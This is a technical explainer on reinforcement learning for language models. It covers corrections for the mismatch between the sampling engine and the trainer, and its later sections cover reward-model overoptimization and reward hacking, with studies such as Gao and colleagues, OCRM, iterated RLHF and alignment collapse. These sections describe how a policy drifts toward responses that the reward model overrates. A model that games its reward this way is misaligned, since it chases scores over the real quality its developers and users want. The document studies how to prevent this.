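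For a dense model with bf16 rollouts, FP16 is the remedy to try first because it adds the least overhead, provided gradients stay within its range. For a mixture-of-experts model, routing replay targets a larger source of error and adds little overhead. Exact agreement is most useful when a developer needs to know whether the numerical discrepancy is causing a failure, or when remedies with less overhead haven't prevented one.

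Even exact agreement leaves the policy lag. On the *DeepSeek-R1* schedule, the last mini-batch would still be 15 updates old.

Asynchronous systems can also make an exact match impossible. In PipelineRL, a token's probability can depend on both old and new weights. An ordinary forward pass in the trainer uses one set of weights for the whole response, so it cannot reproduce that probability even if every kernel matches.

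## Can the update be corrected for the gap that remains?

Most systems keep some numerical discrepancy because removing it slows sampling, and asynchronous systems also have policy lag. The trainer can compensate by reweighting each token or response in the update. Weighting by the exact importance ratio would remove the bias at a given prefix, but a few tokens can have ratios so large that they dominate the batch. Most practical corrections therefore limit the ratio or discard data with extreme ratios. A recent alternative subtracts part of the bias without using ratios.

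For a sampled token, the ratio k = p_old/q measures the numerical discrepancy, and ρ = p_θ/p_old measures the policy lag. Their product is the full importance ratio, p_θ/q. Many systems multiply PPO's clipped term by a limited version of k and rely on the clip to handle ρ.

### Limits on tokens and responses

In the table, K is the product of k over a response of T tokens, A is the advantage, and C, α, β, φ and δ are thresholds that the developer sets.

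| Correction | Weight | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | min(k, C) | the part of a token's weight above C |
| IcePop | k if α ≤ k ≤ β, otherwise 0 | tokens with ratios outside the interval |
| KPop | k if the binary KL divergence is at most φ, otherwise 0 | tokens with a large divergence |
| Sequence truncation | min(K, C) | the part of a response's weight above C |
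| Sequence masking | K if α ≤ K ≤ β, otherwise 0 | responses with products outside the interval |
| GSPO | s = (product of ρ)^(1/T), with PPO's clip applied to s | the gradient of responses that have moved too far |
| Trust-region masking | 1 if the KL divergence is at most δ at every prefix, otherwise 0 | responses with even one large divergence |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 mask | 0 if A < 0 and the mean of log(q/p_θ) exceeds δ, otherwise 1 | below-average responses that have become much less likely |

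Yao and colleagues proposed TIS in August 2025, when they reported the discrepancy between vLLM and FSDP. They found that TIS improved training with ordinary bf16 rollouts and stabilized it even with heavily quantized ones.

If the engine draws a token with probability q, weighting it by w makes it count as if its probability were qw. The exact ratio, p_old/q, restores p_old, while TIS caps the ratio at C and so gives the smaller of p_old and Cq. For a token with probability 0.03 in the trainer and 0.01 in the engine, a cap of 2 gives 0.02. The missing 0.01 reintroduces some of the drift, which is the part of the update that depends on the rewards only through their average.

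IcePop, from the Ling Team, drops tokens with extreme ratios instead of reducing their weight. With typical settings (C = 2 for TIS, and limits of 0.5 and 5 for IcePop), TIS gives tokens with ratios of 0.3, 1, 3 and 8 weights of 0.3, 1, 2 and 2, while IcePop gives them weights of 0, 1, 3 and 0.

KPop judges a token by a KL divergence that considers only whether the model produces this token or any other:

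p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* tests a variant that computes the divergence in both directions and drops the token if either exceeds 2 nats. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.999 and the engine gives it 0.5. The ratio is about 2, so IcePop keeps the token, but the larger divergence is 2.8 nats, so the variant drops it. If the trainer's probability is 0.0001 and the engine's is 0.001, IcePop drops the token because the ratio is 0.1, while the variant keeps it because the divergence is only about 0.001 nats.

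### Weights and masks for whole responses

Unlike token weights, the product K corrects for how often each prefix appears in the rollouts, but its variance can grow exponentially with response length. Li and Liu therefore recommend truncating it, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Swift offers truncation and masking for both tokens and responses, although its masks have only an upper limit.

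A mask on K can discard almost every response. For a response of 300 tokens, limits of 0.5 and 2 require the average log-ratio to be within about 0.0023 nats of zero. When *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* applied these limits to a small mixture-of-experts model, the mask removed 95% of responses. Most of the removed responses probably fell below the lower limit, since sequence truncation, which acts only on products above 2, affected 14% of responses in a separate run.

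Using the geometric mean, K^(1/T), keeps the limit from becoming stricter as responses get longer. Liu and colleagues added this kind of mask to verl, a training library, in October 2025, and report that it resolved a crash in Megatron training. They also say that Cognition, an AI company, uses a sequence mask to train its SWE-grep model. These reports suggest that developers find the masks useful, but don't measure how much the masks help.

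Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a 2025 method from the Qwen team, also uses a geometric mean, replacing the separate token ratios in PPO's objective with one ratio for the whole response. Averaging makes this ratio much less variable, so the usual clip range is only 0.9997 to 1.0004. The range limits the average change per token, but the product of the token ratios can still grow with length. At the upper limit, the product is about 1.5 for 1,000 tokens and 55 for 10,000. If the ratio is computed from p_θ/p_old, GSPO also leaves the numerical discrepancy uncorrected.

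"Trust Region Masking" gives bounds for long responses that depend on the largest divergence at any prefix, so its method discards the whole response if one prefix exceeds the limit. A limit on the average divergence could miss a single large one. The method becomes wasteful for long responses. If each prefix independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, about a third of 4,096-token responses would be discarded.

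According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted their geometric mask. DeepSeek's version discards a response that fails the mask's test only if the response also has a negative advantage. Swift's documentation describes a mask that combines both conditions and uses the engine's recorded probabilities when available.

Negative advantages warrant different treatment because, as Marek and Ryabinin point out, log-probabilities have no lower limit, so repeated negative updates on fixed data can push them down indefinitely. Fresh sampling prevents this because a response that has become unlikely rarely appears again. A stale engine keeps producing such responses, but the mask stops the trainer from pushing their probabilities down further.

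### Calibrated importance sampling

A fixed cap on k treats the same underlying error differently depending on how confident the model is. Calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes, corrects for this by measuring the error in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Writing p for p_old, the difference between the trainer's and the engine's log-odds is

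ε = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))

Taking the exponential and multiplying by 1 − p gives

(1 − p)e^ε = p(1 − q)/q = p/q − p

Since p/q is the ratio k, this means that

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

The same difference in log-odds therefore changes the ratio much less when the trainer assigns the token a high probability. Suppose the trainer's odds are three times the engine's, so that e^ε = 3. The ratio k is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02 when p = 0.99, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 when p = 0.1.

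CIS limits e^ε to 1 + λ for every token. Substituting this limit into the formula for k gives a cap on the ratio that depends on confidence:

weight = min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p))

| Trainer's probability | Exact ratio k | Weight with C = 2 | Weight with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.9 |

The fixed cap changes only the less likely token. With λ = 1, CIS reduces the odds factor from 3 to 2 for both tokens. The default, λ = 2.3, would leave both ratios unchanged because it allows an odds factor of up to 3.3.

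A single threshold makes sense only if ε has a similar spread at every level of confidence. To test this, the CIS paper grouped about 12.3 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B by confidence and measured the typical size of ε and of log k in each group. Across the groups, the typical size of ε varied by a factor of only 1.8, while that of log k varied by about 300,000 times.

CIS has no lower limit on the ratio because ratios below 1 contribute very little variance. In a trained version of the same model, ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in k. CIS does need a minimum for 1 − p, which the team set to 0.005. Without it, the cap for a token with p close to 1 is so near 1 that it cuts off ratios that exceed it only because of rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities. Removing the minimum lowered average accuracy from 34.8% to 29.0%.

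### Tests on three mixture-of-experts models

The CIS team trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM-8K's 7,473 training problems and tested them on five math benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over three random seeds.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 in both programs | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
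| exact k | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| KPop variant | 33.5% | 36.2% | 69.1% |
| sequence truncation | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| sequence masking | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS came first on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method was only 0.4 to 0.7 points, and results varied by a similar amount between seeds. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the lead also depended on the threshold λ. The other positive values of λ gave 32.5% to 34.1%, all slightly below IcePop. On five other benchmarks covering general knowledge and programming, CIS and IcePop were almost equal, at 56.8% and 56.6%.

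There is stronger evidence that it matters which weights are reduced. The team lowered the TIS cap to 1.13 so that it affected 4.3% of tokens, close to the 3.8% that CIS affected. Average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below that of the untrained model, probably because a cap near 1 turns random errors into bias. With a cap of C = 1, a token counts as if its probability were the smaller of p_old and q, so an error in either direction can only reduce its weight. Low-probability tokens lose the most because their ratios vary the most.

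In another experiment, the team raised the smallest weights as well as capping the largest, and accuracy fell to 6.0%. This result is harder to interpret because the uncorrected run, which gives every token a weight of 1 and so raises small weights even more, reached 31.0%. The uncorrected run also skipped the pass that computes p_old, so the weights weren't the only difference between the two runs.

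The advantage of CIS may be smaller for dense models because extreme log-odds errors are much rarer in them. Before training, |ε| exceeded 1 on 1.13% of tokens in Qwen1.5-MoE but on only 0.028% in a dense 14B model. The default cap takes effect at about ε = 1.2, so it would change very few tokens in the dense model.

### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin propose a correction that doesn't use ratios. The drift arises because the mean score is no longer zero when the engine's probabilities differ from the trainer's. Score centering subtracts this mean at each prefix:

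update = A(s − s̄), where s̄ = Σ_v q_v s_v

In the earlier two-token example, the scores for the first token's logit are 0.4 and −0.6, and their mean under the engine is −0.1. Subtracting this mean from each score gives 0.5 and −0.5. If both tokens have the same advantage, the expected update is then zero, as it should be. If the first has an advantage of 1 and the second 0, the expected update is 0.25. The correct value is 0.24, and without the subtraction it would be 0.20.

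The mean covers the whole vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in Qwen3. Storing every log-probability for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin therefore record only the engine's 128 most likely tokens at each position. They estimate the rest from the trainer's probabilities, scaled to sum to the engine's remaining probability. In all their tests, this worked as well as using the full vocabulary.

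In their system, the extra calculation increased training time by less than 1%. Li and colleagues measured a larger slowdown with vLLM, where returning the top 128 probabilities increased sampling time from 6.5 to 14.7 seconds per step and total step time from 50 to 62 seconds.

Marek and Ryabinin added random noise to the engine's weights. At the highest noise level, runs with TIS or IcePop's mask collapsed, and only runs with score centering remained stable. Score centering removes the drift without changing the token frequencies, so this result supports their claim that drift caused the collapse.

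In the Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base runs with 4-bit attention storage, uncorrected training collapsed, and training with IcePop's mask collapsed late in the run. Score centering reached 52% training accuracy and TIS reached 51%. With 8-bit integers and 4-bit integer storage for attention, score centering reached 30%, TIS reached 12%, and every other method reached less than 5%.

The difference is clearest in the harshest setting, but few developers would choose an engine that performs so poorly. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe on purpose, to get results in a few hundred steps that might otherwise take much longer. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. It is still unclear whether the same ranking would hold in a long run with a mild mismatch.

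Hu, in *Welcome to Jian Hu's Blog*, argues that exact score centering adds nothing to importance weights without a cap. Such weights already make the mean score zero and also restore the trainer's token frequencies. Marek and Ryabinin's own formula is consistent with this, since its centering term disappears when the weights are exact. However, the variance of uncapped weights may be too high in practice. In the CIS tests on Qwen1.5-MoE, the gradient norm peaked at about 70 with exact weights and about 3 with CIS, and the exact weights gave lower accuracy.

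If the weights do have a cap, centering can remove the drift that the cap brings back. Marek and Ryabinin combine the two methods by multiplying each score by its capped weight w and subtracting the mean of the weighted scores:

update = A(w s − Σ_v q_v w_v s_v)

### Quantized and stale rollouts need different corrections

Li and colleagues compared the corrections in their 40-step runs on Countdown with Qwen3-0.6B. The engine used FP8, its initial weights, or both, with three runs per setting. The importance weights were p_θ/q, which covers both parts of the mismatch, and were capped at 2. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training. The initial model scored 8.2%, and on-policy training reached 46.5%.

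| Correction | Quantized engine | Stale engine | Quantized and stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| capped importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| capped weights with centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

Score centering matched on-policy training with the quantized engine but did worse than importance weights with the stale engine. Centering removes the drift but still weights the remaining signal by the engine's token frequencies rather than the trainer's. The resulting error is small when the two distributions are close and grows as the trainer moves away from the engine.

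For a choice between two tokens, the size of the error is easy to calculate. Let p and q be the probabilities that the trainer and the engine give the first token. The correct update to its logit is p(1 − p) times the difference between the tokens' advantages, while score centering gives q(1 − q) times this difference. If the engine's probability stays at 0.5, the error grows as follows:

| Trainer's probability | Correct factor | Factor with centering | Centered update compared with the correct one |
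|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.04 times as large |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 1.33 times as large |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 25 times as large |

The error stays roughly constant when the numerical discrepancy is fixed, but it grows through the feedback loop described earlier when the engine is stale. Importance weights avoid this error as long as the ratio stays below the cap. Centering removes the drift that the cap causes, which may explain why the combination did best with the stale engine.

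Differences of about six points in the accuracy table may be due to chance. Importance weights reached 27.1% with an engine that was both quantized and stale but only 20.9% with one that was just stale, and adding quantization would not normally be expected to help. Score centering's results differed by much more, 34 points, between the quantized engine and the stale one. Marek and Ryabinin likewise found that adding importance weights to score centering helped with stale rollouts but made little difference with quantized ones.

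### Which policy PPO uses as its reference

PPO's clip can limit policy lag only if the denominator of its ratio uses the weights that sampled the tokens, rather than the weights at the start of the batch. Suppose a token with a negative advantage had probability 0.50 when the engine sampled it, 0.25 when the batch began and 0.24 after one update. With the sampling weights, the ratio is 0.24/0.50 = 0.48, which is below the usual limit of 0.8, so the clip stops the trainer from lowering the probability further. With the weights at the start of the batch, the ratio is 0.24/0.25 = 0.96, so the trainer keeps lowering the probability.

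Li and colleagues tested PPO with the policy at the start of each batch as the reference, making four updates per batch. With a stale engine, accuracy fell to zero with or without the clip. To measure how far a run had moved from on-policy training, they divided its KL divergence from the on-policy model by the usual divergence between two on-policy runs. The ratio was 699 with the clip and 534 without it, so the clip did not protect the run when used with this reference.

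Marek and Ryabinin found that PPO collapsed with a quantized engine but not with stale rollouts. Li and colleagues attribute both results to the reference policy. They argue that when the reference policy uses the sampling weights, the ratio includes the lag but not the numerical discrepancy, so the clip limits only the lag.

This explains the stale runs better than the quantized ones. Marek and Ryabinin computed all their ratios from the engine's recorded probabilities, so these included the numerical discrepancy. Their own explanation is that the clip was designed for changes in the policy, but numerical errors can trigger it before the policy has changed.

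### The discrepancy-lag correction

Importance weights failed in Li and colleagues' stale runs with Qwen3-1.7B once the effective sample size fell below half the batch. Accuracy dropped from 33.4% before training to 0.5% by step 40. As the ratios spread out, more tokens exceed the cap, which brings back the bias that the weights were meant to remove.

Li and colleagues' discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) treats the two sources separately. The trainer runs an extra forward pass at the sampling weights to separate lag from numerical discrepancy. It then uses the lag ratio ρ as the token weight, with PPO's clip relative to the sampling weights, and subtracts the engine's mean of the weighted scores:

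update = A(mρs − Σ_v q_v m_v ρ_v s_v)

Here m is 0 for a token the clip removes and 1 otherwise. The clip also removes tokens with negative advantages and ratios above 3. When the effective sample size of ρ falls below half the batch, the trainer copies its current weights to the engine, which resets the lag to zero. With no lag, every ρ is 1 and DLC is the same as score centering.

On Qwen3-0.6B, DLC reached 31.7% with the stale engine. This is no better than the 32.0% from capped importance weights with centering, which didn't need the extra pass. The results on Qwen3-1.7B were more favorable:

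| Correction with a stale engine | Accuracy at step 40 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| score centering | 15.9% | 62 seconds |
| capped importance weights | 0.5% | 53 seconds |
| capped weights, copying the trainer's weights at the same threshold | 36.6% | 53 seconds |
| DLC | 51.9% | 113 seconds |
| on-policy training, for comparison | 57.6% | 50 seconds |

Copying the weights accounts for much of the improvement. Each DLC run copied them once in 40 steps, and two of three runs collapsed without copying. With importance weights alone, the effective sample size fell below the threshold two to five times per run, and one of the three runs still collapsed. The experiment doesn't test capped weights with centering on this model, although that method came closest to DLC on the smaller one. It also doesn't test thresholds other than one half, so a different value may work better.

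DLC had no practical benefit in these runs, which tested only its mechanism. On-policy training was both faster and more accurate. Sampling took only 6.5 seconds per step, so reusing old weights saved almost no time. About 19 seconds of DLC's step came from an unnecessary calculation in the software, but DLC would still be slower without it. Such a correction is more likely to be worthwhile when long responses make sampling the bottleneck.

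In a more realistic test, the engine received new weights after every step and was at most four versions behind. DLC reached 55.9%, capped importance weights 52.9%, and on-policy training 56.8%. Without correction, the score fell to zero. Li and colleagues ran each method only once, so the difference between the two corrections may not be meaningful.

In a single run of each correction on Qwen3-8B with the stale engine, DLC reached 49.6% accuracy, slightly below capped weights with centering (51.8%) and score centering alone (51.4%). The model trained with score centering ended up 89 times as far from the on-policy model as two on-policy runs were from each other, while the model trained with DLC ended up 3.1 times as far. A large distance from on-policy training therefore doesn't always mean low accuracy, at least after 40 steps.

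All of these runs used short arithmetic puzzles, with responses of at most 377 tokens. They can show whether a correction fails quickly, but not whether it stays stable for hundreds of steps. They also provide little evidence about long responses. None of the token-level corrections removes errors in prefix frequency, and these errors have more time to build up when responses are long.

### Comparison of the corrections

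"Both" in the second column means that the correction responds to numerical discrepancy and policy lag together.

| Correction | Source addressed | Bias left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | discrepancy if the weight is k, both if it is p_θ/q | tokens above the cap; wrong prefix frequencies | close to score centering with 4-bit attention storage, but failed on a stale 1.7B model |
| IcePop | discrepancy | dropped tokens; wrong prefix frequencies | second on two of three models in the CIS tests |
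| KPop | discrepancy | dropped tokens; wrong prefix frequencies | a variant beat no correction on all three models |
| Sequence truncation | discrepancy | responses above the cap | beat no correction by 0.1 to 1.3 points |
| Sequence masking | discrepancy | dropped responses | removed 95% of responses in one test |
| GSPO | lag | numerical discrepancy; response weights that are only averages | worse than no correction on one model, second on another |
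| Trust-region masking | both | dropped responses | theoretical bounds; absent from the CIS and score-centering comparisons |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 mask | both | all mismatch in the responses it keeps | DeepSeek used it; absent from the same comparisons |
| CIS | discrepancy | large positive log-odds errors; wrong prefix frequencies | first on three mixture-of-experts models, by small margins |
| Score centering | discrepancy | the engine's token and prefix frequencies | matched on-policy accuracy with FP8 rollouts, but reached only 12.2% with stale ones |
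| Capped weights with centering | both | signal from capped tokens; wrong prefix frequencies | 46.0% with FP8 and 32.0% with stale rollouts on a 0.6B model |
| DLC | both | clipped tokens; wrong prefix frequencies until the next weight copy | 31.7% on a stale 0.6B model and 51.9% on a stale 1.7B model |

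## How does a policy's drift from its reward model's data lead to reward hacking?

A reward model tends to be accurate on responses like those it was trained on, which usually come from the policy before reinforcement learning, and less reliable on others. It underrates some responses and overrates others, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward the overrated ones and away from the underrated ones, so the scores increasingly overstate the quality of the policy's responses on average. This leads to reward hacking, in which the reward model's scores rise while actual quality stalls or falls.

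### How optimization magnifies a small error

Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores 1% of the initial policy's responses 2 points too high. The average error is only 0.02 points. Exactly one response is overrated in about 2% of pairs drawn from the initial policy, so a test on held-out pairs would hardly reveal the problem.

Now train the policy with a KL penalty of strength β and the initial policy p_ref as the reference. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty is

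p*(y) = p_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If ordinary responses score 0 and overrated ones score 2, training multiplies the odds of an overrated response by e^(2/β). With β = 1 this factor is 7.4, and with β = 0.25 it is about 2,981.

| Policy | Share of overrated responses | Average error | KL from the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial | 1% | 0.02 | 0 |
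| optimum at β = 1 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.08 nats |
| optimum at β = 0.25 | 97% | 1.94 | 4.3 nats |

With the weaker penalty, the trained reward rises by about 1.9 points, but quality doesn't change. If the overrated responses were 1 point worse than the others but still scored 2 points higher, the trained reward would rise by the same amount and quality would fall by almost a point.

On-policy sampling does not prevent this shift. A system with no numerical discrepancy and no policy lag would reach the same 97%.

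### Measured curves of trained and true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its responses with the gold model.

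The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimization. The team measured distance from the initial policy as d = √KL and found that two simple curves described the gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses without changing the policy's weights and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gain in true reward is d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 points when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats.

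Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still fit the results when they extended n to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The gold score rose less for a policy with 6 billion parameters than for one with 1.2 billion, and it peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

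Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the gold reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus such noise, the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, the expected gold reward rises half as much as the proxy reward. A decline requires another kind of error, such as errors that grow as responses become less like the training data.

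In their runs, adding a KL penalty did not change the gold reward at a given KL, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

### How much drift can the preference data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

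√( min(log M, K) )

The formula combines two limits from a simple model in which the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy within K nats of the initial one cannot raise the average reward by more than s√(2K). The other limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, at most s√(2 log N) above the mean.

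Once K exceeds roughly log M, the data cannot support any further gain. Adding data raises the maximum gain slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the maximum gain by only 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. For these tests, they selected or reweighted responses from the initial policy instead of training a new one by reinforcement learning. The formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, so it can help set a budget for K but can't predict the damage from exceeding it.

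### Why more of the old data may not help

The model behind this formula doesn't limit what the proxy can learn from the data, but real reward models have limited capacity. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that this can leave them wrong even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy.

Suppose a response's quality is 2x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 100 words. The initial policy writes anything from 0 to 100 words with equal probability, and the reward model can learn only a straight line. The line that best fits these responses has a slope of +1, and collecting more of them would not change that. The policy therefore learns to write more, and at 300 words the line predicts a quality of about 3.2 when the true value is −3. A line fitted to responses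 of 100 to 200 words would have a slope of −1, so it would reward the policy for writing less.

Statisticians call this covariate shift with a misspecified model. A misspecified reward model cannot match the true reward on every response, so its best fit depends on which responses are weighted most heavily, and the usual training loss is computed on the initial policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that the estimated policy gradient is therefore generally wrong after the first policy update, and that training may not reach the best policy however long it continues.

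Old data can still be useful. If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, the same parameters would be best for both the old and new distributions, and training on enough old comparisons would in principle find them.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Their remedy, off-policy corrected reward modeling (OCRM), makes old comparisons count in proportion to how likely the current policy is to produce them. For a pair in which annotators preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

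w × log(1 + e^(R(y_l) − R(y_w)))

with w = p_θ(y_w) p_θ(y_l) / ( p_ref(y_w) p_ref(y_l) )

The logarithm is the ordinary reward-model loss, and w is the importance ratio for the pair. If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write the preferred response and half as likely to write the rejected one, w is 1.5. The method needs no new labels, because an annotator's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

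Recomputing the weights after every update would take too long. OCRM instead trains the policy on 100,000 samples, retrains the reward model on the same comparisons with new weights, and repeats. It also moves the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy, because the new reward model should be more accurate near that policy.

The variance of the weights limits the method, just as the variance of importance ratios limits their use in the policy update. In the earlier example at β = 0.25, only about 10 of 100,000 comparisons from the initial policy would pair two overrated responses, but those 10 would carry 94% of the total weight. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reward model's error that is proportional to the largest possible weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest possible weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee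 therefore requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

The language-model experiments reduced the variance by capping the ratio at 10 and then raising it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight was then 1.0023, and a pair whose original ratio was e^(−100) would still have a weight of about 0.90. The retrained reward model therefore minimized nearly the same loss as the original.

The table gives the share of responses that an 8B gold model preferred to reference answers from the dataset. The OCRM figures are for three rounds. DPO and WPO train on fixed responses.

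| Task and policy | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9% (GRPO) | 79.8% |
| chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

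OCRM won every comparison, though only the first row averages results over several random seeds. It also beat PPO, by 70.4% to 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the results. In a timing test, OCRM took 19% longer than PPO.

However, much of the gain seems to come from moving the KL reference. In a single-seed test with Pythia 1B, PPO scored 59.6%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and full OCRM reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. In another test, other exponents from 0.003 to 0.03 gave 70.0% to 74.3%, with no clear trend. Given these results and the nearly equal weights, it is unclear whether reweighting itself helps for language models.

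A small experiment by Ackermann and colleagues gives clearer evidence for the principle. It used the full weights, with a two-dimensional action in place of text. As the policy moved, the first reward model became less accurate and the true reward began to fall. Retraining it with the weights restored accuracy near the current policy, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum.

Moving the reference can itself lead to reward hacking. If the reward model stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, four rounds at β = 1 multiply the odds of an overrated response by e² four times. The resulting policy is the same as after a single round at β = 0.25, and 97% of its responses are overrated. Ackermann and colleagues did find that a lower β improved PPO, but no value they tried matched OCRM.

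### Fresh labels over several rounds

New comparisons between the current policy's responses address the shift more directly. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect such comparisons, retrain the reward model and train the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a policy with 410 million parameters, a reward model with 70 million and a gold model with 7 billion as the annotator. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, and they ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds.

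In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL if the policy restarted from its original weights each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every design.

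The best reward models were trained on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth round, they had four times as much data as in the first, so part of their advantage came from quantity. But reward models trained on only the newest comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, even though they had the same amount of data as it did. This supports the idea that it matters which policy wrote the responses.

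The most reliable way to start each round was to return the policy to its weights from before reinforcement learning. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, and their mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, which leaves the policy with too little variety to find better responses. Policies that started from a mixture of old and new weights improved steadily on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

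The plateau after three rounds may not apply to larger systems, since these models were small. Also, 1,000 comparisons is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance, so some of the early improvement may have come from later rounds adding data that the first round lacked.

### A policy that influences its reward model's data

Repeated rounds also create a feedback loop, because the policy's responses become the reward model's next training data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by generating responses, and the reward model then fits the labels on them.

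They show that the gradient of the policy's eventual reward has two parts. One is the ordinary policy gradient with the reward model held fixed. The other, the parameter-steering term, accounts for how the policy's responses will change the reward model. Standard training leaves this term out, which is equivalent to using R(y) where the full calculation uses

R(y) + g · I(y)

Here I(y) is the change in the reward model's parameters when its training data gives response y slightly more weight, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward.

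Computing I(y) exactly is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues consider only the effect of a response on its own score. If U(y) is the response's true quality, the correction is then proportional to

−(R(y) − U(y)) × ‖∇R(y)‖²

where the gradient is with respect to the reward model's parameters. The correction lowers the reward of an overrated response, because an accurate label would lower its score at the next retraining. Suppose a response scores 5 but deserves 3, its squared gradient is 4, and the correction has a coefficient of 0.1. The corrected reward is 5 − 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 4.2, so a response that scores 4.5 and deserves it would now win.

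Without the correction, the policy moves toward overrated responses, and by the time retraining fixes those errors, the policy has moved on to others. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. The exact steering term may not prevent it, because the term favors any response whose label raises the policy's future scores, whether or not those scores are deserved. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which gives it a single minimum. In their neural-network simulation, this assumption failed at all 81 checkpoints they examined.

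That simulation used a ten-dimensional action in place of text. Standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. Without the correction, using a larger reward model or keeping all past data also largely prevented the collapse. Keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably help, which agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that reward models do best when they train on all earlier comparisons.

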